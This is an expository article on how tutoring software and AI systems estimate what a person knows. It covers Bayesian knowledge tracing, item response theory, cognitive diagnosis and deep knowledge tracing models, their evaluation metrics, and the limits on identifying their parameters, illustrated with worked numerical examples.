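# How accurately AI systems can infer what a person knows or understands

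## What it means to infer what someone knows

Teachers, advisers and colleagues estimate what other people know, and so do computer systems that teach people or act for them. Tutoring software estimates a student's skills in order to choose the next exercise. An AI assistant that explains a plan and asks for approval needs some idea of whether the person understood the explanation. Neither people nor computers can observe knowledge directly, so they have to infer it from what someone says and does, including their answers, remarks, self-ratings and consent.

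Suppose an AI assistant manages a small firm's customer records. It proposes to copy the oldest records to an archive and then delete them from the main database, and explains that the deletion is permanent. The owner replies, "Yes, that makes sense, go ahead." The assistant now has permission, but it is less clear that it has evidence that the owner understands the plan, because the owner could have typed the same words after skimming the message.

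Speakers face the same difficulty with each other. *Grounding in Communication* (Clark and Brennan, 1991) analyses an exchange in which Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She checks the question ("have a car?"), he says "yeah", and she begins her answer with "no". Alan doesn't have positive evidence that she understood him until she says "no", which answers that particular question. The owner's "that makes sense" is weaker evidence because it would fit almost any explanation.

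### Four things people call knowing

The owner may know that deletion is permanent, and she may know how to restore a record from the archive. She may also understand why the copying has to come before the deleting, or only believe that she understands. Any of these can be present without the others, and an assistant that treats them as one thing will misjudge her.

Geometry lessons show that knowing a fact differs from having a skill. LearnLab's *Knowledge component*, a reference page for researchers on learning, describes one student who can state that vertical angles (the opposite angles where two lines cross) are equal, and another who gives the right angle every time but cannot state the rule. Both "have" the knowledge component, the field's term for one skill or fact that a system tracks. The term also covers false rules, such as "if two angles look equal, conclude that they are equal".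 This makes it much broader than the philosopher's "justified true belief", which is useful because a student with that false rule will get plenty of answers right.

Understanding why something holds is another kind of knowledge. Someone pairing a phone with a wireless speaker may ask "How does this work?" and want instructions, not an account of short-range radio. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* uses this example to argue that people confuse being able to operate a device with understanding its mechanism. The difference affects what a helper should do next. Koedinger, Rau and McLaughlin (2023), in *Different Goals Imply Different Methods*, point out that memorizing an arbitrary fact (the Earth is the third planet from the sun) and grasping the reasoning behind a scientific principle call for different teaching.

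People's belief that they understand something is a poor guide to what they actually know. *Understanding, fast and shallow* describes experiments in which Rozenblit and Keil found that people overestimate their grasp of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts or procedures.

### Stand-ins for the truth

An observer has to infer what a person knows from what that person does. The National Research Council's *Knowing What Students Know* (2001) bases its account of testing on this point. A test samples only some of what a person can do, and the result can vary with the format of the questions or the person's health that day. The person may also guess an answer correctly or slip on a question they understand. The Council adds that data become evidence only in relation to a conjecture. For example, an owner's "go ahead" to a deletion is strong evidence that she consents to it, but much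 weaker evidence that she knows it is permanent.

Koedinger, Corbett and Perfetti, quoted in *Multimedia Learning with Cognitive Tutors* (2026), define a knowledge component as something that "can be inferred from performance on a set of related tasks". In *Language Bottleneck Models for Qualitative Knowledge State Modeling*, Berthon and van der Schaar (2025) describe inferring what someone knows as an inverse problem, in which a hidden state of knowledge produces the answers and the system has to work backwards from the answers to that state.

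The accuracy of inferences about what someone knows can't be checked directly, because there is no true value to compare them with. Researchers therefore compare them with a substitute.

The most common measure of what a person knows is their next answer, which tutoring systems record by the million without extra data collection. But success during practice can be temporary. *Learning Versus Performance* (Soderstrom and Bjork, 2015) reviews decades of experiments in which performance during training differed from lasting learning. In one, from 1969, people practised climbing a ladder with either long or short rests. The group with short rests climbed fewer rungs during training but had caught up with the other group on a delayed test. Judging the tired group by their next attempt during training would have underestimated what they had learned.

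*Metrics for Evaluation of Student Models* (Pelánek, 2015) describes another weakness of recorded answers. If a tutoring system wrongly treats two skills as one, it can declare both mastered when a student does well on the first. The student then sees very few questions on the second, so the record contains few of the answers that would expose the mistake.

A later test shows whether success was temporary and, if its questions are new, whether the person can apply the knowledge to new cases. But it samples performance on only one day, and the person may have learned or forgotten things since the system made its estimate. A self-rating is quick to collect, but it measures people's belief that they understand, so it is suitable only when that belief is what one wants to measure. It also misses skills that people have but cannot describe.

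Experts can often see more than a score shows. The National Research Council gives the example of a statistics teacher who needs to know that a student confuses conditional with compound probability, not just that the student is weak on probability. But the expert reasons from the same visible behaviour as the software, so if the two agree, they may both be right, or the same lucky answers may have misled them both.

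Some researchers avoid these problems by simulating students. Slater and Baker, in *Degree of Error in Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Estimates*, generated artificial answer records because nobody can know a real student's true probability of learning or slipping. With simulated students, researchers can compare an estimate with the truth, and the estimate can fall short. Berthon and van der Schaar simulated a student who had mastered addition but forgot to carry, and who failed on negative numbers and on anything involving a 6. A standard diagnostic model, which predicted 90% of the simulated answers correctly, put this student's proficiency in addition at 0.59. That score reflects the student's difficulties but doesn't identify them for a teacher. Artificial students can only show how well a method would work if real people learned and made mistakes in the way the researcher assumed.

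### How to score an estimate

Accuracy is the share of yes-or-no predictions that are correct. If people get 66 out of 100 recorded answers right, a program that always predicts "right" has an accuracy of 66%. This is a base-rate baseline, a prediction that ignores the individual and uses only how people do on average. A model with 70% accuracy makes four more correct predictions per hundred answers than this baseline.

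Even those four extra correct predictions may reflect the difficulty of the questions rather than anything about the individual. Suppose 90 of the answers are to ordinary questions, of which people get 63 right, and 10 are to hard questions, of which they get 3 right. A program that predicts "right" for every ordinary question and "wrong" for every hard one will be correct 63 + 7 = 70 times.

In the answers that Berthon and van der Schaar selected from Eedi, a mathematics platform, students were right 68% of the time, so always predicting a right answer would be 68% accurate. Nine knowledge-tracing models, which update an estimate of a student's knowledge after each answer, were between 63% and 72% accurate. The best model beat the 68% baseline by four percentage points, and four of the nine fell below it.

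Accuracy also loses information, because it treats a prediction of 0.51 the same as one of 0.99. Other measures use the probabilities themselves. The table shows scores for three sets of predictions about the same five answers, three right and two wrong. A prediction above 0.5 is taken to mean that the answer will be right.

| | Model's predictions | Same predictions, halved | Base rate for everyone |
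|---|---|---|---|
| For the three right answers | 0.9, 0.8, 0.4 | 0.45, 0.40, 0.20 | 0.6, 0.6, 0.6 |
| For the two wrong answers | 0.6, 0.3 | 0.30, 0.15 | 0.6, 0.6 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 40% | 60% |
| AUC | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.50 |
| Correlation with the outcomes | 0.54 | 0.54 | undefined |
| Mean absolute error | 0.36 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Average prediction (60% were right) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.60 |

AUC, short for "area under the curve", is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen right answer a higher prediction than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ordering gives 1. Three right answers and two wrong ones make six pairs of a right and a wrong answer. The model orders five of them correctly and fails only on the pair where the right answer got 0.4 and the wrong one got 0.6. Its AUC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83, even though its accuracy is no better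 than the base rate.

Pelánek notes that halving every prediction does not change AUC. *Recovering Stranded Discrimination in Knowledge Tracing* (Yan, Tang and Shimada, 2026) proves the general result that any strictly increasing rescaling leaves AUC unchanged, because it keeps every pair of predictions in the same order and AUC depends only on that order. Correlation, which measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together, also stays the same when every prediction is halved or has the same constant added to it.

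A model can rank people perfectly and still be wrong about every one of them. Suppose four people score 90, 80, 70 and 60 on a test, and a model estimates 60, 50, 40 and 30. The order is right and the correlation is 1, but the mean absolute error, the average distance between estimate and true score, is 30 points. Estimating the average score of 75 for everyone would reduce that error to 10 points, but would not separate the strongest from the weakest. Ranking may be enough for a school with a limited number of places on a remedial course. An assistant deciding how much to explain about databases to a firm's owner needs an estimate of her level, and gains little from knowing that she understands them better than some other user.

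A model can be good at ordering answers by how likely they are to be right and still be far off about how often students succeed. XES3G5M is a collection of answers to Chinese mathematics exercises, and in the part that Berthon and van der Schaar used, students were right 85% of the time. Google's language model Gemma 3 27B, which was not trained on these records, had an AUC of 0.78 and an accuracy of 33%. AKT, a knowledge-tracing model that was trained on them, had an AUC of 0.68 and an accuracy of 87%. Gemma therefore ordered the answers better than AKT, but its accuracy was far below the 85% that always predicting "right" would have achieved. It apparently leaned towards predicting "wrong" because it had not been trained on data showing how often these students succeed.

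Mean absolute error can also be misleading when the outcomes are single answers rather than test scores. Pelánek gives the example of a student who answers correctly with a constant probability of 0.7. A model that always predicts 0.7 is exactly right, and its expected error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A model that always predicts 0.9 has a lower expected error, 0.7 × 0.1 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.34, even though its prediction is wrong. Squaring the errors before averaging them gives the correct model the lower error (0.21 versus 0.25), so Pelánek recommends squared error, or a related measure called log-likelihood, for models of skill.

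Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the predicted thing happens: of the answers to which a model gives a 70% chance, about 70% should turn out right. A model can be confident and badly calibrated, as *On Applications of Natural Language Processing and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) observes. It can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. If people get 66% of answers right, predicting 0.66 for everyone is calibrated and separates nobody from anybody. A standard decomposition of the average squared error makes the missing ingredient visible:

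average squared error = miscalibration − resolution + uncertainty

Resolution is how far the outcomes in a model's different prediction groups depart from the overall average, and uncertainty depends only on the base rate. The constant prediction has zero miscalibration and zero resolution, so its error equals the uncertainty, 0.66 × 0.34 = 0.224. Suppose another model correctly sorts people into two equal groups, one with an 86% chance of success and the other with 46%. It is equally well calibrated, but because it tells people apart, its resolution is 0.2² = 0.04, which lowers its error to 0.184.

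Researchers disagree about which measure should be primary. *MBP-KT* (2026), which presents a knowledge-tracing model, mainly uses AUC because it remains reliable when right answers far outnumber wrong ones. This is a fair reason, since a model that always makes the same prediction cannot score above 0.5. Pelánek objects that tutoring systems act on the predicted probability itself, for instance by ending practice once it passes a threshold, and AUC does not measure whether that probability is accurate. The choice of measure can change which model ranks first. When he compared 15 models on 20 simulated datasets, the same model ranked first on both AUC and squared error in only 7 of them.

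A higher AUC does not necessarily reflect better information about the person. Yan and colleagues corrected existing models' predictions question by question and raised AUC by 2.6 percentage points on a widely used set of tutoring records, but the gain came from better information about the questions.

The longest record of such inferences comes from tutoring software, where researchers have worked out how to estimate knowledge from answers and what answers cannot reveal. Experiments on how well people judge others' knowledge and their own provide a human standard for newer tests of language models. Other evidence comes from tutors and assistants that acted on their estimates, as the assistant must once the owner has told it to go ahead.

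## How learner models turn answers into an estimate of knowledge

A tutoring system keeps a learner model, which is its stored estimate of what one student knows. To revise that estimate after an answer, it needs a rule linking knowledge to answers. If the student is learning along the way, it also needs a rule for how knowledge changes between one question and the next. Ghosh, Heffernan and Lan (2020), in *Context-Aware Attentive Knowledge Tracing*, write the two rules as functions, where "~" means "depends, with some chance involved, on":

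answer now ~ f(knowledge now)

knowledge now ~ g(knowledge at the previous question)

The main families of learner model can represent knowledge as a yes or no for each skill, a single number on a scale, or a few hundred unnamed numbers. Some families leave out g because they assume that nobody learns during the test.

### Bayesian knowledge tracing

*Knowledge Tracing in the ACT Programming Tutor* (Corbett and Anderson, 1992) describes software that taught university students to write short programs. The tutor contained several hundred rules for writing programs and estimated the probability that the student had learned each one. It revised that estimate whenever an exercise called for the rule, and it set extra exercises until every rule in the section had a probability of at least 0.95. *Modeling Student Knowledge* (Corbett, McLaughlin and Scarpinatto, 2000) gives an example of such a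 rule from algebra: to solve aX = b for X, divide both sides by a.

Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) assumes that a student either has a skill or lacks it. It uses four probabilities for each skill. The example values below come from *Properties of the Bayesian Knowledge Tracing Model* (van de Sande, 2013), which uses them to plot how the model behaves.

| Probability | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
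| Initial knowledge, L | The student has the skill before the first question | 0.36 |
| Guess, G | A student without the skill answers correctly anyway | 0.30 |
| Slip, S | A student with the skill gets the question wrong | 0.05 |
| Learning, T | A student without the skill picks it up from one question | 0.10 |

Suppose 1,000 students fit this description. Of the 360 who have the skill, 342 answer the first question correctly and 18 slip. Of the 640 who lack it, 192 guess correctly. That makes 534 right answers, 342 of them from students with the skill, so a student who answers correctly has the skill with probability 342/534, or 0.64. BKT then allows for learning from the question itself. A tenth of the remaining 0.36 moves across, which brings the estimate to 0.68. In symbols:

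after a right answer: L′ = L(1 − S) / [L(1 − S) + (1 − L)G]

after a wrong answer: L′ = LS / [LS + (1 − L)(1 − G)]

then, in both cases: new L = L′ + (1 − L′)T

The next table follows one student who answers two questions correctly and the third incorrectly.

| Answer | Estimate before | Predicted chance of a right answer | After weighing the answer | After the learning step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
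| Right | 0.360 | 0.534 | 0.342 / 0.534 = 0.640 | 0.640 + 0.360 × 0.10 = 0.676 |
| Right | 0.676 | 0.740 | 0.6426 / 0.7397 = 0.869 | 0.869 + 0.131 × 0.10 = 0.882 |
| Wrong | 0.882 | 0.873 | 0.0441 / 0.1268 = 0.348 | 0.348 + 0.652 × 0.10 = 0.413 |

One mistake nearly cancels two successes because the slip value is low. A student with the skill is about 3 times as likely to answer correctly as one without it (0.95/0.30), while a student without the skill is 14 times as likely to answer incorrectly as one with it (0.70/0.05). If the third answer had also been right, the estimate would have reached 0.96, and the programming tutor would have stopped setting exercises on the skill.

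The order of the answers also affects the estimate. If the student had made her mistake first (wrong, right, right), her final estimate would have been 0.71, because BKT allows for the possibility that she learned the skill after the mistake. It can't attribute a late mistake to forgetting, because it assumes that students never forget a skill they have learned.

The model assumes that a student is as likely to learn after a wrong answer as after a right one. As a result, van de Sande shows, the estimate settles at T(1 − G)/(1 − G − S), which is 0.11 here, however many questions a student gets wrong in a row. Below that level, a wrong answer raises the estimate. With the example values, a student who starts at 0.05 and gets the first question wrong moves up to 0.10. Shchepakin, Sankaranarayanan and Zimmaro, in *Parametric Constraints for Bayesian Knowledge Tracing from First Principles*,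 want a wrong answer always to lower the estimate, so they rule out starting values below that level. But this means the starting estimate can't be close to zero, even for a student who almost certainly lacks the skill. Guess and slip must also add up to less than 1, because otherwise right answers would lower the estimate and wrong answers would raise it.

Developers estimate the four values for each skill by fitting the model to earlier students' answers, though those answers may not determine the true values. The basic version gives every later student the same four values, but students differ more than this allows. When Corbett and Anderson divided 25 programming students into two groups by test accuracy, the best-fitting value for initial knowledge averaged 0.63 in the stronger group and 0.49 in the weaker one. Corbett and colleagues later adjusted the values for each student based on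 the student's error rate. They converted each probability to odds, multiplied the odds by a personal weight, and converted the result back to a probability. With a weight of 2, a learning probability of 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9) becomes 0.18 (odds of 2 to 9).

BKT also estimates each skill separately, so evidence that a student can multiply doesn't change the estimate for addition. Slater and Baker note that most versions count only the first attempt at a question. According to *KT Learning Lab 1*, a set of teaching notes, these versions usually score a request for help as a wrong answer. A student who knows the rule but asks for a hint to be safe will therefore look as if she doesn't know it.

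### Item response theory

An examination poses a different problem. Nobody teaches the candidates between questions, so there is little learning to follow, but the questions differ in difficulty, which basic BKT ignores within a skill. Item response theory (IRT) predicts each answer from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Girard, Pinto and colleagues (2026), in *RegKT*, give the formula for its simplest version, the one-parameter or Rasch model:

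P(right) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − b))

Here θ is the person's ability and b is the question's difficulty, both on the same scale. The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between them. When ability equals difficulty, the chance is 50%. One unit more ability raises it to 73%, two units more to 88%, and one unit less lowers it to 27%.

Ability in this sense is a position relative to the difficulty of the questions, not the share of a subject that someone knows. Adding 5 to every ability and every difficulty would leave the predictions unchanged. Like other measures of knowledge, ability has no known true value to check an estimate against. Even the "ground-truth" proficiency in one of the *RegKT* graphs is only an estimate from the full dataset, according to a footnote.

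Suppose a test has three questions with difficulties of −1, 0 and 1, and someone gets two of them right. Under the Rasch model, the ability that best fits this result is the one at which the expected number of right answers is also two. That ability is 0.80, where the chances of getting each question right are 0.86, 0.69 and 0.45, which add up to 2.00. The estimate is the same whichever two questions the person got right and whatever order they answered in, so it doesn't matter whether they missed the easiest question or the hardest.

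Ignoring the order of answers makes sense for a test in which nobody learns, because every answer is evidence about the same fixed ability and combining many answers evens out lucky and unlucky ones. It makes much less sense for practice, where ability can change. If the questions were equally hard, a student who got five wrong, grasped the method and got the next five right would receive the same ability estimate as one who alternated between right and wrong answers throughout.

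Researchers can add learning to the formula by counting a student's earlier attempts, successes and failures on each skill, as several models mentioned by Ghosh and colleagues do. IRT also has a direct mathematical link to BKT. Suppose that BKT students can forget. At each question, a student without the skill gains it with probability 0.3, and a student with the skill loses it with probability 0.1. After many questions, the chance of having the skill settles at 0.3/(0.3 + 0.1), or 0.75. If θ is the logarithm of the learning probability and b is the logarithm of the forgetting probability, this fraction becomes the Rasch formula. Guessing then sets a floor on the chance of a right answer and slipping sets a ceiling, as in fuller versions of IRT.

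This link requires a learning probability specific to the person and a forgetting probability specific to the question. Basic BKT has neither, and because it excludes forgetting, it assumes that every student will learn the skill with enough practice. The link shows that the two formulas can agree about a student whose knowledge has stopped changing on average, but not that the ability examiners measure is really a speed of learning.

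### Cognitive diagnosis models

A teacher can't tell from a single ability score which skill a student lacks. Cognitive diagnosis models are meant to identify missing skills from test answers, using a table called a Q-matrix that lists the skills each question needs. Gu and Xu (2017), in *The Sufficient and Necessary Condition for the Identifiability and Estimability*, study a basic model of this type called DINA ("deterministic input, noisy output 'and' gate").

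The "and" means that, apart from guesses and slips, a student answers a question correctly only if she has all the skills it needs. Having one of two required skills is no better than having neither, and being strong in some other skill doesn't make up for the gap. Each question has its own guess and slip probabilities, but in the example below they are 0.2 and 0.1 for every question. The four columns on the right show the chance of a correct answer for each combination of skills.

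| Question | Skills needed | Neither skill | Adding only | Rewriting only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/5 + 2/5 | Adding | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.9 |
| Write 1/2 in sixths | Rewriting | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| 1/2 + 1/3 | Adding and rewriting | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.9 |

Suppose a student gets the first question right, the second wrong and the third right. DINA assumes that, given her skills, her answers are independent of each other, so their probabilities multiply. For a student who can only add, this pattern has a probability of 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.144. For one with both skills it is 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.081, for one with neither it is 0.032, and for one who can only rewrite fractions it is 0.004. If the four combinations of skills were equally common, dividing each figure by their total gives a 55% chance that she can only add and guessed the third answer, and a 31% chance that she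 has both skills.

A student who got the first two questions right and the third wrong would have the same total score but a different diagnosis. "Adding only" and "rewriting only" would each have a 36% chance, and "both" only 20%. "Both" is less likely even though the student has just shown each skill separately, because in this example a lucky guess is more likely than a slip, and three questions are too few to overcome that.

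The number of possible combinations doubles with each extra skill, so ten skills give 1,024. The model also has to estimate how common each combination is among test-takers. Like basic IRT, it doesn't model how people learn. Berthon and van der Schaar distinguish cognitive diagnosis, which assumes that knowledge stays constant, from knowledge tracing, which follows it as it changes.

### Deep knowledge tracing and attention

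BKT and DINA both need someone to decide in advance which skills each question requires. In *Deep Knowledge Tracing* (2015), Piech, Bassen and colleagues argue that real exercises rarely involve only one concept, as BKT assumes, and that understanding may not be all-or-nothing. They propose deep knowledge tracing (DKT), a neural network that takes in a student's answers one at a time and predicts the next one. DKT can use expert labels but doesn't need them.

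One of their datasets came from the Khan Academy website, where students worked on 69 types of mathematics exercise. With 69 types, each answer can enter the network as a row of 138 numbers, two for each type. One of these is 1, to mark which exercise the student did and whether she got it right, and the other 137 are 0. The network combines the row with its hidden state, a set of 200 numbers carried over from the previous answer, to produce a new hidden state. From this it calculates 69 probabilities, one for each type of exercise:

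new state = tanh(A × answer + B × old state + c)

predictions = σ(D × new state + e)

A, B and D are tables of weights, and c and e are lists of constants. The function tanh maps each number to a value between −1 and 1, and σ, the S-shaped curve from the Rasch formula, maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. In this simple form the network has about 82,000 adjustable numbers, whereas BKT would need 276 to track one skill for each exercise type. The network makes 69 predictions at each step, and training adjusts the network's numbers to improve only the prediction for the exercise the student did next.

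The hidden state contains everything the network has retained about the student, but none of its 200 numbers stands for a particular skill. *A Survey of Knowledge Tracing* (2021) concludes that a student's mastery can't be determined explicitly from the hidden state, and *DIKT* (2026) describes most later deep models in similar terms. *Deep Knowledge Tracing is an implicit dynamic multidimensional item response theory model* (Vie and Kashima, 2023) treats DKT as a form of IRT with many abilities that change over time, which suggests that the 200 numbers might be those abilities. The second formula fits this reading, because each prediction depends on a weighted sum of the numbers plus a constant, much as a Rasch prediction depends on ability minus difficulty. But even if the numbers are abilities, nothing ties any one of them to a particular skill, such as square roots.

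Each of DKT's 69 named outputs is the chance of a right answer, which differs from the chance that the student has the skill. After the three answers in the BKT example, the estimated chance that the student had the skill was 0.41, but the predicted chance of a right answer to a fourth question was 0.41 × 0.95 + 0.59 × 0.30 = 0.57. BKT gives both figures, but DKT gives only the equivalent of the 0.57, which doesn't separate knowledge from guessing.

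DKT's predictions can also move in the wrong direction. Yeung and Yeung (2018), in *Addressing Two Problems in Deep Knowledge Tracing via Prediction-Consistent Regularization*, trained it on records from ASSISTments, an online mathematics tutor. When one student got a question on ordering decimals wrong, the predicted chance of success on that skill went up. They attribute this to the training, which rewards only the prediction of the next answer. If students who fail on decimals often go straight on to fail on ordering fractions, the network learns to lower its prediction for fractions after a wrong answer on decimals, but it isn't trained to lower its prediction for decimals as well.

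Yeung and Yeung used the records to test whether the network had discovered that decimals are a prerequisite for fractions. Students got a fractions question wrong 82% of the time after a mistake on decimals, and a decimals question wrong 80% of the time after a mistake on fractions. The dependence runs both ways, which counts against a prerequisite. Penalizing the network for contradicting the answer a student had just given reduced the problem without making its next-answer predictions worse. BKT's estimate can also rise after a mistake, but its formula shows exactly when and why.

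Several researchers have tried to make these networks easier to understand. A successor called DKVMN keeps a fixed table of concepts and a changing record of the student's level on each. The network learns the concepts itself, however, and Girard and colleagues note that earlier work questioned how accurate and interpretable they are. Their model, RegKT, adds an ability estimate to DKT's outputs and trains the network to keep it close to the Rasch model's estimate for the same student. Teachers can follow this number over time, but the training treats another model's estimate as the correct value.

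Newer models use attention, the technique at the heart of large language models, to weigh a student's past answers afresh for each new question. AKT, the model that Ghosh and colleagues developed, works like this:

1. It represents each question, and each answer to a question, as a list of numbers.
2. It scores how similar the new question is to each past question, and shrinks the scores of older ones.
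3. It turns the scores into weights that add up to 1.
4. It uses the weights to average the lists for the past answers, and a further network turns the result into a probability.

Suppose a student has answered one similar question just now, another similar one ten questions ago, and an unrelated one in between. If the similar questions each score 3, the unrelated one scores 0, and scores shrink by about 10% with each step into the past, then the recent similar question gets roughly 79% of the weight, the older similar one 16%, and the unrelated one 5%.

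Ghosh and colleagues call the weighted average the student's knowledge state, but it depends on the question. At any given moment, the same student has one state for a question on prime numbers and another for a question on Venn diagrams, so AKT has no single description of what the student knows. The weights show which past answers a prediction is based on, which is useful for checking the prediction, but a teacher would still have to work out which skills the student has.

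AKT and *simpleKT* (2023), a plainer attention model, also use the older Rasch model's idea that questions on the same skill can differ from each other. *simpleKT* represents a question as the average of the skills it covers plus an adjustment for that question.

### What all of them take for granted

All these models assume that an answer reflects the student's own knowledge and some luck. This assumption holds only if the model uses the right list of skills and the student makes an honest effort without outside help. A record of right and wrong answers rarely shows whether those conditions are met.

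BKT and DINA can only detect skills that are on their lists. Berthon and van der Schaar simulated a student who failed on anything involving a 6, and a model whose list had no entry for sixes could not identify that problem. DKT doesn't need a list, but it can only detect differences that the exercises reveal. If a shortcut solves every exercise on a topic, right and wrong answers won't separate students who use the shortcut from those who understand the topic.

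Corbett and Anderson suspected that their programming tutor had credited students with rules they hadn't learned. Its early exercises used simple lists, which students could handle with everyday ideas about lists. They could get the answers right without grasping that lists in Lisp, the programming language, can contain other lists. Corbett and colleagues report that students in later studies did worse on tests than the tutor predicted, and that the gap was larger for those with weaker factual knowledge (a correlation of −0.63). The researchers argue that these students had learned rules that worked only inside the tutor, such as choosing whichever operator was not yet ticked off on its progress display.

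The assumption of honest effort is built into the guess and slip values, which reflect how careful earlier students were. Suppose the student in the BKT example rushed the third question, raising her chance of slipping on it from 0.05 to 0.30. The estimate of her knowledge after the mistake should then be 0.79, but a tutor that still uses 0.05 will put it at 0.41. If carelessness leaves a pattern in the sequence of answers, DKT may detect it, but its predictions will then reflect the student's habits as well as her knowledge.

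Outside help causes the opposite error. It produces right answers, so the model overestimates what the student knows. In high schools that used the laboratory's mathematics tutors, Corbett and colleagues saw students at neighbouring computers help each other. They thought this could be good for learning but could "reduce the validity of knowledge tracing". The tutors' last hint often stopped short of the answer, so that students would ask the teacher instead of copying it. A tutor can account for its own hints, but it has no record of help from other students.

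If a classmate or a chatbot supplies three right answers in a row, BKT raises its estimate for the student in the example from 0.36 to 0.96 and ends her practice. Because those answers are no evidence of what she knows, the estimate should have risen only through the learning step, to 0.53. Even that assumes she learns as much from copying an answer as from working it out.

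## Mathematical limits on what answers can reveal

Even when a student works alone and makes an honest effort, her answers may not show what she knows. A student who thinks the longer of two decimals is always larger will correctly place 0.35 above 0.2 and 0.472 above 0.3, as will one who understands decimals. A thousand such questions can't distinguish the two students, but a question that compares 0.35 with 0.4 probably can.

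Developers of learner models face a similar problem when they estimate guess, slip and other values from earlier students' answers. A model is identifiable if enough data would narrow its values to a single setting. If two settings fit equally well but imply different things about the student, more data of the same kind won't show which is right.

### Three settings with the same class average

Beck and Chang (2007), in *Identifiability*, argued that Bayesian knowledge tracing (BKT) has this flaw. They compared three hypothetical settings that share a slip probability of 0.05 and a learning probability of 0.10 but differ in how often students guess correctly and how many have the skill at the start. The second is the example from the previous section. The third has values similar to those for Project LISTEN's Reading Tutor, which uses a speech recognizer to listen to children read aloud and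 often accepts misread words.

All three settings predict almost the same class averages: about 53% of students answer the first question correctly, 61% the third and 79% the tenth. The predictions differ by at most about 0.2 percentage points, because of rounding. But the BKT update rule gives very different estimates for a student who has answered one question.

| Guess | Initial knowledge | Chance she has the skill after one right answer | After one wrong answer |
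|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 100% | 15% |
| 0.30 | 0.36 | 68% | 13% |
| 0.53 | 0.01 | 12% | 10% |

Van de Sande explained the coincidence by solving for the average. With L for initial knowledge, G for guess, S for slip and T for learning, it is:

average success on question n = 1 − S − A × (1 − T)^(n − 1)

where A = (1 − S − G) × (1 − L)

The average approaches 1 − S, because in basic BKT everyone eventually learns the skill and then fails only by slipping. A is how far below that ceiling the class starts, and here the gap shrinks by a tenth with each question. The curve therefore depends only on S, T and A. Guessing and initial knowledge affect it only through A, so a developer can lower one and raise the other without changing the curve. In the second setting A is 0.65 × 0.64 = 0.416, and the other two settings give the same figure apart from rounding.

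The choice of setting affects how much practice a tutor gives its students. Beck and Chang calculated that an average student would need 24 practice opportunities to master the skill under the first setting and 32 under the third. (With a learning probability of exactly 0.10, the formula gives 21 and 29, the same gap.) The program that developers used to fit Cognitive Tutors, a family of mathematics tutors, capped guess values at 0.30. That cap excludes the third setting but allows the first two and infinitely many between them. Beck and Chang concluded that there was no statistical reason to prefer any of them.

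### What the average leaves out

A class average doesn't show which students gave which answers. Tutoring systems record each student's answers, and those records can be used to tell the three settings apart. The next table shows what each setting predicts for 1,000 students.

| Guess | Initial knowledge | First question right | Second question right | Both right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.56 | 532 | 574 | 505 |
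| 0.30 | 0.36 | 534 | 576 | 395 |
| 0.53 | 0.01 | 534 | 576 | 309 |

When nobody can guess, a student who gets the first question right must have the skill, so she will almost certainly get the second right too. In the third setting, her first right answer was probably luck, so it hardly changes the forecast for her second.

The last column follows from a formula:

share with both right = (1 − S)² − (1 − S)(2 − T)A + (1 − T)A² / (1 − L)

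The averages on the first three questions determine S, T and A. L is then the only unknown in this formula, so the share of students who got both answers right determines L. G then follows from A. So four observable percentages determine all four BKT values.

The calculation works under three conditions. Some students must lack the skill at the start, because otherwise nobody's answers would show how often students guess. The learning probability must lie strictly between 0 and 1. Students who have the skill must also answer correctly at a different rate from those who don't (G must not equal 1 − S), because otherwise the answers contain no information about the skill.

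BKT is a hidden Markov model, in which an unseen state changes step by step and produces each observation. *The Misidentified Identifiability Problem of Bayesian Knowledge Tracing* (Doroudi and Brunskill, 2017) uses an existing theorem about such models to prove that BKT is identifiable under mild conditions on its values. Van de Sande had already reached the same conclusion with a different argument. The guess value affects the update after a right answer differently from the update after a wrong one, so no change to the other values can compensate for it in both. His argument requires data that include both right and wrong answers. He recommended that developers fit BKT by maximum likelihood instead of by matching average curves. Maximum likelihood scores a set of values by the probability it gives to each student's whole sequence of answers.

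The reply is correct, so Beck and Chang's claim holds only for averages. But identifiability guarantees the right values only if there are enough data and BKT's assumptions are true. Beck and Chang's own experiment shows how bad the fitted values can be in practice. They used maximum likelihood to fit the model to about 1.95 million words read by 360 children in the Reading Tutor, treating each of the 3,532 distinct words as a skill. They then picked three words at random from different parts of the range. According to the fitted values, an average child would need 302 encounters to master "bought", 5,306 to master "Rome" and 22,313 to master "twist". For about a quarter of the words, the learning probability was 0.002 or less.

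### How many students are enough

The figures for 1,000 students differ by far more than chance would explain. But in a class of 30, the three settings predict that about 15, 12 and 9 students will get both questions right, and chance typically moves such a count by two or three. A teacher who saw 12 could not confidently rule out either of the other settings. Longer sequences would help, but a small class can leave the values very uncertain even when the model is identifiable.

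Most BKT software hides this uncertainty by reporting one best value for each parameter. *StanBKT* (Pradhan, Pei and colleagues, 2026) presents a program that reports a range of plausible values instead. They tested it on 100 simulated students who had each answered about 24 questions on one skill. The program estimated initial knowledge at 0.45, against a true value of 0.40. The standard deviation was 0.055, so anything from about 0.34 to 0.56 remained plausible. Their version of BKT also allows forgetting, which the program estimated at 0.022, more than double the true value of 0.010. Pradhan and colleagues say the program recovered the true values, but this overstates its accuracy, since the true forgetting and slip values were both more than two standard deviations from the estimates.

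Small samples make it especially hard to compare teaching methods with BKT. Pradhan and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 688 sixth-grade students solved 29 arithmetic problems each. The spacing and colours of the problems each matched the order of operations, conflicted with it or were neutral, giving nine combinations with 70 to 80 students in each. Even averaged over the colour conditions, the estimated effect of matching spacing on the learning probability was −0.005, with a 95% interval from −0.016 to 0.008. If the learning probability were 0.04, as in their simulation, this interval would cover anything from a 40% cut to a 20% rise. The effect of conflicting colours on guessing was much clearer, at −0.082 with an interval from −0.121 to −0.040.

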